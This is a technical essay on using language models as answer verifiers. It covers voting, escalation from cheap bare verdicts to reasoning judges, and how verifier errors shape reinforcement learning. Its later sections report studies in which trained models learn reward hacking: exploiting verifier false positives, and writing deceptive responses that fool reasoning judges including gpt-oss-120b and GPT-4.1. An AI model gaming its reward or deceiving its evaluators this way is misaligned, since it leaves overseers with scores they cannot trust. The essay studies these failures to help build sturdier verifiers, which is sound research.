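For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning cost less than three votes and was more accurate. Neither method helped the two smallest models much. Even seven votes did not significantly improve results overall, because the models mostly repeated the same verdict, right or wrong. GPT-5.4 improved with little reasoning, reaching 0.760 at low effort for $3.95.

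These may not have been strictly bare verdicts, because outputs without reasoning still averaged 40 to 51 tokens. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, gave another sign of this. With a one-token verdict, voting converges on the most probable verdict, which is also what the model returns at temperature zero. But GPT-5.4 Nano's κ was 0.564 at temperature zero and 0.761 with seven votes at temperature one, so its verdicts probably depended on other text that it wrote first.

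When a verifier gives its verdict without any reasoning first, a developer who can see the token probabilities has no reason to sample it repeatedly and take a vote, because one pass gives the probability that repeated sampling would only estimate. Combining votes from different models could in principle correct individual models' errors, but Laddha and colleagues found that combining three of their best judges added only 0.06 points. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more favourable to voting on long agent tasks, especially coding, and suggests starting with three to five votes.

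### Escalation

Escalation uses reasoning only where a cheaper method leaves doubt. For answer verification, it can work in three steps:

1. **Match the answers by rule.** A program extracts the final answer and tests whether it is the same string as the reference or algebraically equal to it. If it is, the program accepts the response. If not, it passes the response on.
2. **Take a bare verdict.** The verifier's confidence *q* is the larger of its probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect". If *q* is at or above a threshold *τ*, such as 0.9, the verdict is final.
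3. **Reason about the rest.** The same verifier, or a stronger one, writes out its reasoning and gives a new verdict, which replaces the first.

The first step should not reject anything, because Math-Verify misses many correct responses. Judging by its scores on Chen and colleagues' generalization set, Math-Verify accepted 215 correct mathematics responses, while GPT-4o accepted 371 without reasoning, so Math-Verify must have rejected at least 156. Questions that require a particular form, such as a simplified fraction, should skip this step, because an algebraically equivalent answer can still be in the wrong form.

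Let *m* be the share of responses that matching settles and *e* the share of the remainder that goes on to reasoning. A bare verdict costs *c*₁ and a reasoned one *c*₂, and matching costs almost nothing. The accuracies are *a*₀ for matched responses, *a*₁ for confident bare verdicts and *a*₂ for reasoned verdicts on the escalated responses. Then:

- average cost = (1 − *m*) × (*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂)
- accuracy = *m* × *a*₀ + (1 − *m*) × ((1 − *e*) × *a*₁ + *e* × *a*₂)

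Suppose matching settles 40% of responses with 99% accuracy. A small verifier judges the rest for 0.02 cents each. It is confident about 80% of them and right on 98% of those. The remaining 20% go to a large reasoning verifier, which costs 1 cent per response and is right on 90% of them, compared with 70% for the small one. The average cost per response is 0.6 × (0.02 + 0.2 × 1), or 0.13 cents, and the overall accuracy is 97.4%. Without the large verifier, the accuracy would be 95.0%, so each extra correct verdict costs 5 cents.

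That result depends on the small verifier making more errors when its confidence is low. Escalating the same number of responses at random would raise accuracy by only 0.5 points, and each extra correct verdict would cost 25 cents.

Escalation also means paying for the input twice. For the responses left after matching, it is cheaper than reasoning about all of them only if the escalated share *e* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. That limit is 35% with GPT-4o's costs on the xVerify test set, and 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol if the reasoning takes 5,000 tokens, as in the price table. Escalation therefore saves most when the reasoning is long or the first verifier is much cheaper than the second.

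### Tests of escalation

Li, Miao and colleagues tested the second and third steps with JEV, a service from TypeSafe AI, as the first stage. JEV returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and typically answered in 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

In the main tests, JEV judged each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its probabilities. The researchers fixed the thresholds before evaluation. In the table, the RewardBench and first JudgeBench rows use a threshold of 0.9. The last two rows come from a live test on new material with stricter thresholds.

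| Pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE correctness (400) | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, second set (170) | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

Escalation roughly matched GPT-6 everywhere, but the saving shrank as the material got harder. In a live run on 510 of the pairs, escalation cut the median wait from 2.10 to 0.27 seconds, but the 95th percentile only fell from 4.49 to 4.26 seconds, because an escalated pair has to wait for both judges.

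JEV's weaknesses fit the distinction between matches a verifier can recognise and matches it has to derive. It was within about two points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but 14 points behind in mathematics and 28 in logic puzzles. Most of its errors also came with low confidence. In single judgments, only 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

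None of these pairs involved matching an answer to a reference. In the closest test of escalation, the judges checked 3,000 short answers against supplied evidence. With a threshold of 0.9, which the researchers had not fixed in advance for this test, escalating 17% of the answers kept 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy at a fifth of its cost. The escalation tests did not include a set of 150 multiple-choice replies with a reference answer. On those replies, JEV alone agreed with the labels 94.0% of the time and GPT-6 96.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

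### Choosing when to escalate

A threshold that works on one set of responses can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same selection method chose a threshold of 0.7 from a sample that included only 32 JudgeBench pairs. At that threshold, the two judges together scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

 The sample behind that choice had contained only 32 JudgeBench pairs.

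Li, Miao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labelled items from the developer's own data, with a margin for chance. Both judges assess every item. For each candidate threshold, an item scores 1 if only the escalation procedure is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. If *d* is the average score, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of items, a threshold is acceptable when:

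*d* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02

The developer then picks the acceptable threshold with the fewest escalations. Choosing by the average alone lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of simulations, while the rule with the margin did so in about 5%.

No confidence threshold helps if the first verifier is as confident when wrong as when right. One measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. JEV's AUROC was 0.84 on pairs written in the same style, 0.76 when the wrong response was more elaborate, and 0.50 on long prose judged without a reference. A fine-tuned verifier that applies an old rounding rule with high confidence has the same problem, because the responses it misjudges never reach the reasoning step.

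The second judge may also share the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Escalation still matched the best language-model judge on seven test sets at less than half the cost, but it rarely did much better.

A developer can also decide whether to reason before taking any verdict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, train a small routing model to do this for pairs of responses. It maximises the expected number of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget. In effect, it chooses reasoning when:

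expected gain in accuracy > *λ* × extra cost

Here *λ* is the minimum number of extra correct verdicts required per extra unit of spending. If a developer will pay at most 5 cents for an extra correct verdict and reasoning adds 0.115 cents to the cost of each verdict, reasoning has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by at least 2.3 points. When the researchers switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off, the gains from reasoning were largest in mathematics and coding, and small or negative in safety and knowledge. A router trained on one mix of questions can estimate these gains poorly on another, so the researchers' training method gives extra weight to the cases where the router does worst.

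Routing avoids processing the input twice, but it requires predicting from the question and responses alone where reasoning will help. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of agents that solve tasks, found that models can't yet make this kind of prediction reliably when choosing their own effort settings. Starting at the lowest effort and raising it after each failure worked well in that study, but only where a reliable check could detect the failure. A verifier usually has no such check on its own verdicts, so escalation has to rely on confidence instead.

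## What the choice does to models trained on the verdicts

A verifier's errors on a benchmark make the tested model's score inaccurate without changing the model, but errors during reinforcement learning affect what the model learns to write. If the verifier rejects every answer written in an unusual notation, the model learns to avoid that notation, which usually does little harm. But if the verifier accepts some kind of wrong answer, training can make such answers more common, so the verifier makes this mistake more and more often.

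### How random errors shrink the reward

Suppose a verifier's errors don't depend on what a response looks like. It accepts each right response with probability *t*, the true positive rate (the same thing as recall), and each wrong response with probability *f*, the false positive rate. The reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one, so:

- expected reward for a right response = *t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × 0 = *t*
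- expected reward for a wrong response = *f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × 0 = *f*
- gap between them: *J* = *t* − *f*

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. Statisticians call *J* Youden's index.

Most of the studies below train with GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, as in SCI-Verifier's training. If a share *a* of the responses is right, the average reward is *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*, or *f* + *J* × *a*. Subtracting this average leaves:

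- right response: *t* − (*f* + *J* × *a*) = *J* × (1 − *a*)
- wrong response: *f* − (*f* + *J* × *a*) = −*J* × *a*

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − *a* and −*a*, so random errors shrink the learning signal by the factor *J*. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the errors change that too.

The table applies this to the made-up verifiers from the earlier example with 45 right and 55 wrong responses.

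| Verifier | Accuracy | *t* | *f* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 36/45 = 0.80 | 1/55 = 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Lenient | 90% | 44/45 = 0.98 | 9/55 = 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Accepts everything | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training as a competition between right and wrong responses. When *J* is positive, the right responses eventually displace the wrong ones, and the verifier's errors only slow training. At a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with an error-free verifier. At 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they used artificially corrupted rewards to train a 3B model to write Python code.

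Real training runs are finite, though, and the type of error matters even when errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, lists final scores from Rad and colleagues' experiments at a *J* of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the same factor and gives another reason a model may never catch up. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Errors weaken the reward but not this penalty, so the model settles at a lower accuracy.

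Models can still learn when many of the verdicts are wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions (*J* = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Reasoning looks slightly better in Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o test when measured by *J* instead of accuracy. On the generalization set's mathematics questions, GPT-4o accepted 19 more right responses and 20 more wrong ones when it reasoned. The published scores imply that only 20% to 24% of the 1,948 responses were right, so the 19 responses raise *t* by four or five percentage points, while the 20 raise *f* by just over one, and *J* grows by about 0.03. If the errors were random, the verdicts reached with reasoning would train a model slightly faster. The 20 extra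 false positives could do harm, however, if a model could learn to produce more responses like them.

### Errors that a model can learn to produce

A verifier's errors are rarely random. It tends to misjudge particular kinds of response, and a model in training can learn to write more or fewer of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the problem formally. Training maximises the probability that the verifier accepts a response:

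*P*(accepted) = *P*(right and accepted) + *P*(wrong and accepted)

A model can raise this sum by increasing either term. Raising the second is called reward hacking.

Suppose that at the start of training 10% of a model's responses are right, 2% are wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts, and 88% are wrong and rejected. The false positive rate is 2/90, or about 2%, and *J* is 0.98. The accepted wrong responses get the same reward as the right ones. If training multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor until the rejected ones are gone, the model ends up right 10/12 of the time, or 83%. The verifier accepts every wrong response that remains, so the false positive rate has risen from 2% to 100% and *J* has fallen to 0, although the verifier hasn't changed. Learning then stops because all responses get the same reward. If the verifier's errors were random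 instead, every wrong response would have an expected reward of only 0.02, and wrong responses would gradually disappear.

The outcome can be worse than this. A single trick may work on every question, while the right answer changes from one question to the next, so a model can learn the trick faster than it learns to solve the problems.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an exact checker for arithmetic problems. They trained two models, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the unaltered checker. Random errors and false negatives tied to a particular format slowed training but hardly affected final accuracy. Even a checker that at first rejected almost every right answer only delayed learning, because the models found a way of writing that it accepted.

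False positives that the models could learn to trigger were much more harmful. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong numbers within a fixed margin of the right one. Within about 50 steps, it accepted nearly every wrong response, and the models stopped improving well below their normal accuracy. When the researchers halved the margin by allowing errors in only one direction, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. With some other false positives, accuracy fell almost to zero.

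Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded behaviour appears at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany right answers. Rewarding a common behaviour that accompanies right answers usually makes progress stall, while rewarding a common one that accompanies wrong answers makes accuracy collapse. A rare behaviour that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear before it does damage. A verifier's accuracy and *J* don't reflect these effects. In the table above, the lenient verifier has a slightly larger *J* than the strict one, but it would probably be the worse choice if its nine false positives shared a pattern that a model could learn.

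### Training runs with different verifiers

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base using rewards from several verifiers. The table gives the trained models' scores on two years of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and on MATH500, averaged over 32 attempts. It also lists how accurately each verifier judged VerifierBench when told to answer directly.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on VerifierBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
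|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | – | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 78.5% | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

Replacing the rules with any of the language models made a large difference, but the choice of language model mattered much less. Qwen2.5-32B was almost 15 points less accurate than Su and colleagues' verifier on VerifierBench, yet the model it trained scored higher on two of the three tests. VerifierBench's filter lowers Qwen2.5-32B's score, which explains part of this mismatch. The larger CompassVerifier was more accurate than the smaller one, but the model it trained scored higher only on MATH500. AIME has 30 problems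 a year, so one point is about a third of a problem, and repeating the training could easily change how the models rank.

These runs show that verifiers that normally give a verdict without reasoning, such as Su and colleagues' verifier and CompassVerifier, can train a model well. They don't show whether reasoning would have helped. Qwen3-14B may have reasoned before its verdicts, but it also differs from the other verifiers in size and training, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

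In a later version of the xVerify paper, Chen and colleagues added a similar experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B. Using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the source of reward improved the result by only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, even though xVerify-7B was almost ten points more accurate than Math-Verify on mathematics answers in Chen and colleagues' own test set. One likely reason for the small gain is that the trained model adapted to Math-Verify's rules. Gupta and Joshi note that it learned to put its answer in a LaTeX box, which Math-Verify can read. A model can't adapt in this way if the rules fail on the content of the answer, as with "sodium chloride" and NaCl.

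The training questions probably explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained some models with a rule-based verifier and others with a language model as the verifier, and found that a strong language model matters much more when answers are hard to check. They saw less benefit on competition problems, probably because many of the answers are plain numbers.

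Rule-based checkers can also harm training more than you'd expect from their error rate if their mistakes cluster on the same questions. When a checker can't parse the reference answer, it may reject every correct response to that question. All eight responses then get the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from the question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, errors on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though some of that may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

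### Whether reasoning protects against reward hacking

ByteDance says it built a verifier that reasons partly to resist reward hacking. This is plausible because a verifier that has to compare the response's answer with the reference explicitly should detect when the response doesn't contain a real answer. But ByteDance's published accuracies for its two verifiers come from fixed sets of responses, so they don't show whether either verifier stays accurate when a model spends hundreds of training steps learning what that verifier accepts.

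Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (first titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*). They wrote 13 kinds of deceptive response to 471 mathematics questions and gave them to a range of verifiers along with the reference answers. The two xVerify models, which give verdicts without reasoning, were almost never fooled, while the verifiers that write reasoning often were. The weakest of these accepted some kinds of deceptive response most of the time. Larger models were usually harder to fool.

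The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with several of these verifiers. Math-Verify checked each response first, and the language-model verifier judged only those that Math-Verify rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged a sample of 1,000 responses, so a growing gap between its verdicts and the training reward would reveal reward hacking.

| Verifier used after Math-Verify | Writes reasoning | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
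|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | yes | 20.4 | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | yes | 17.8 | 55.6 |
| General-Verifier | yes | 18.4 | 57.0 |
| xVerify-3B | no | 21.7 | not reported |

The fine-tuned reasoning verifier was more accurate than the model it came from, but it failed when its verdicts were used as the training reward. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o marked fewer answers correct, and the trained model's accuracy collapsed. The table shows that model's best checkpoint, from before the collapse. With xVerify-3B as the verifier, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts until the end.

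Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier is easier to mislead with a deceptive response when it writes out its reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to consider only whether the answer is right. They recommend training with verifiers that give only a verdict.

Huang and colleagues' results show that the reasoning verifiers they tested were easier to exploit, but not that the reasoning was the cause. The verifiers that gave only a verdict were all xVerify models, which also had different training data, and the researchers didn't test any verifier in both formats. Some reasoning verifiers also worked well in training. Training with the untuned 1.5B verifier produced the highest average reported in the table, even though that verifier was easy to fool in the earlier test. Huang and colleagues think that Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wasn't capable enough to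 find the verifier's weaknesses. On general science questions, the model scored 45.0% when trained with General-Verifier, which was also easy to fool, and 41.4% when trained with rules alone. With the fine-tuned verifier, it scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

Training against a verifier that gives only a verdict can fail too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten mathematics runs collapsed when models trained against a judge with a yes-or-no output. Fine-tuning the judge on responses that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search still found others that did. Their survey also includes a test in which OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it replies, was fooled less often than GPT-4o. ByteDance could therefore be right about its own verifier. It trained that verifier with rewards for correct verdicts, while Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier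 learned by imitating examples of reasoning and had only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Training on both formats

A direct test would train the same model twice with the same verifier and reference answers, once on verdicts given without reasoning and once on verdicts given after reasoning. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though one may exist.

The closest experiment did not use reference answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to score the quality of responses to general requests from 0 to 9. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict them, either directly or after reasoning. The reasoning judges also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge agreed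 with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree.

Models trained with the direct judges earned more and more reward while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. This happened even with a 14B direct judge, while a 4B reasoning judge trained a model that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Judges that reasoned for longer trained higher-rated models. Giving the direct judges written marking criteria from gpt-oss-120b did not close the gap. But the reasoning judges took a lot of compute. The researchers ran them on 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the model.

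But the high ratings were misleading, because the judge's reasoning had not prevented reward hacking. Training with the 4B reasoning judge had taught a Llama-3.1-8B model to write deceptive responses that fooled that judge and two stronger ones, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. On the creative writing section of a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 scores, the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

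A reference answer should make this kind of deception harder, because the verifier has something definite to compare the response with. But deception is still possible. Huang and colleagues' verifiers all had references, and one still failed. They detected the failure by comparing the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts. The same check using gpt-oss-120b's verdicts would have missed the deceptive responses that Liu, Yu and colleagues found by reading the model's output.
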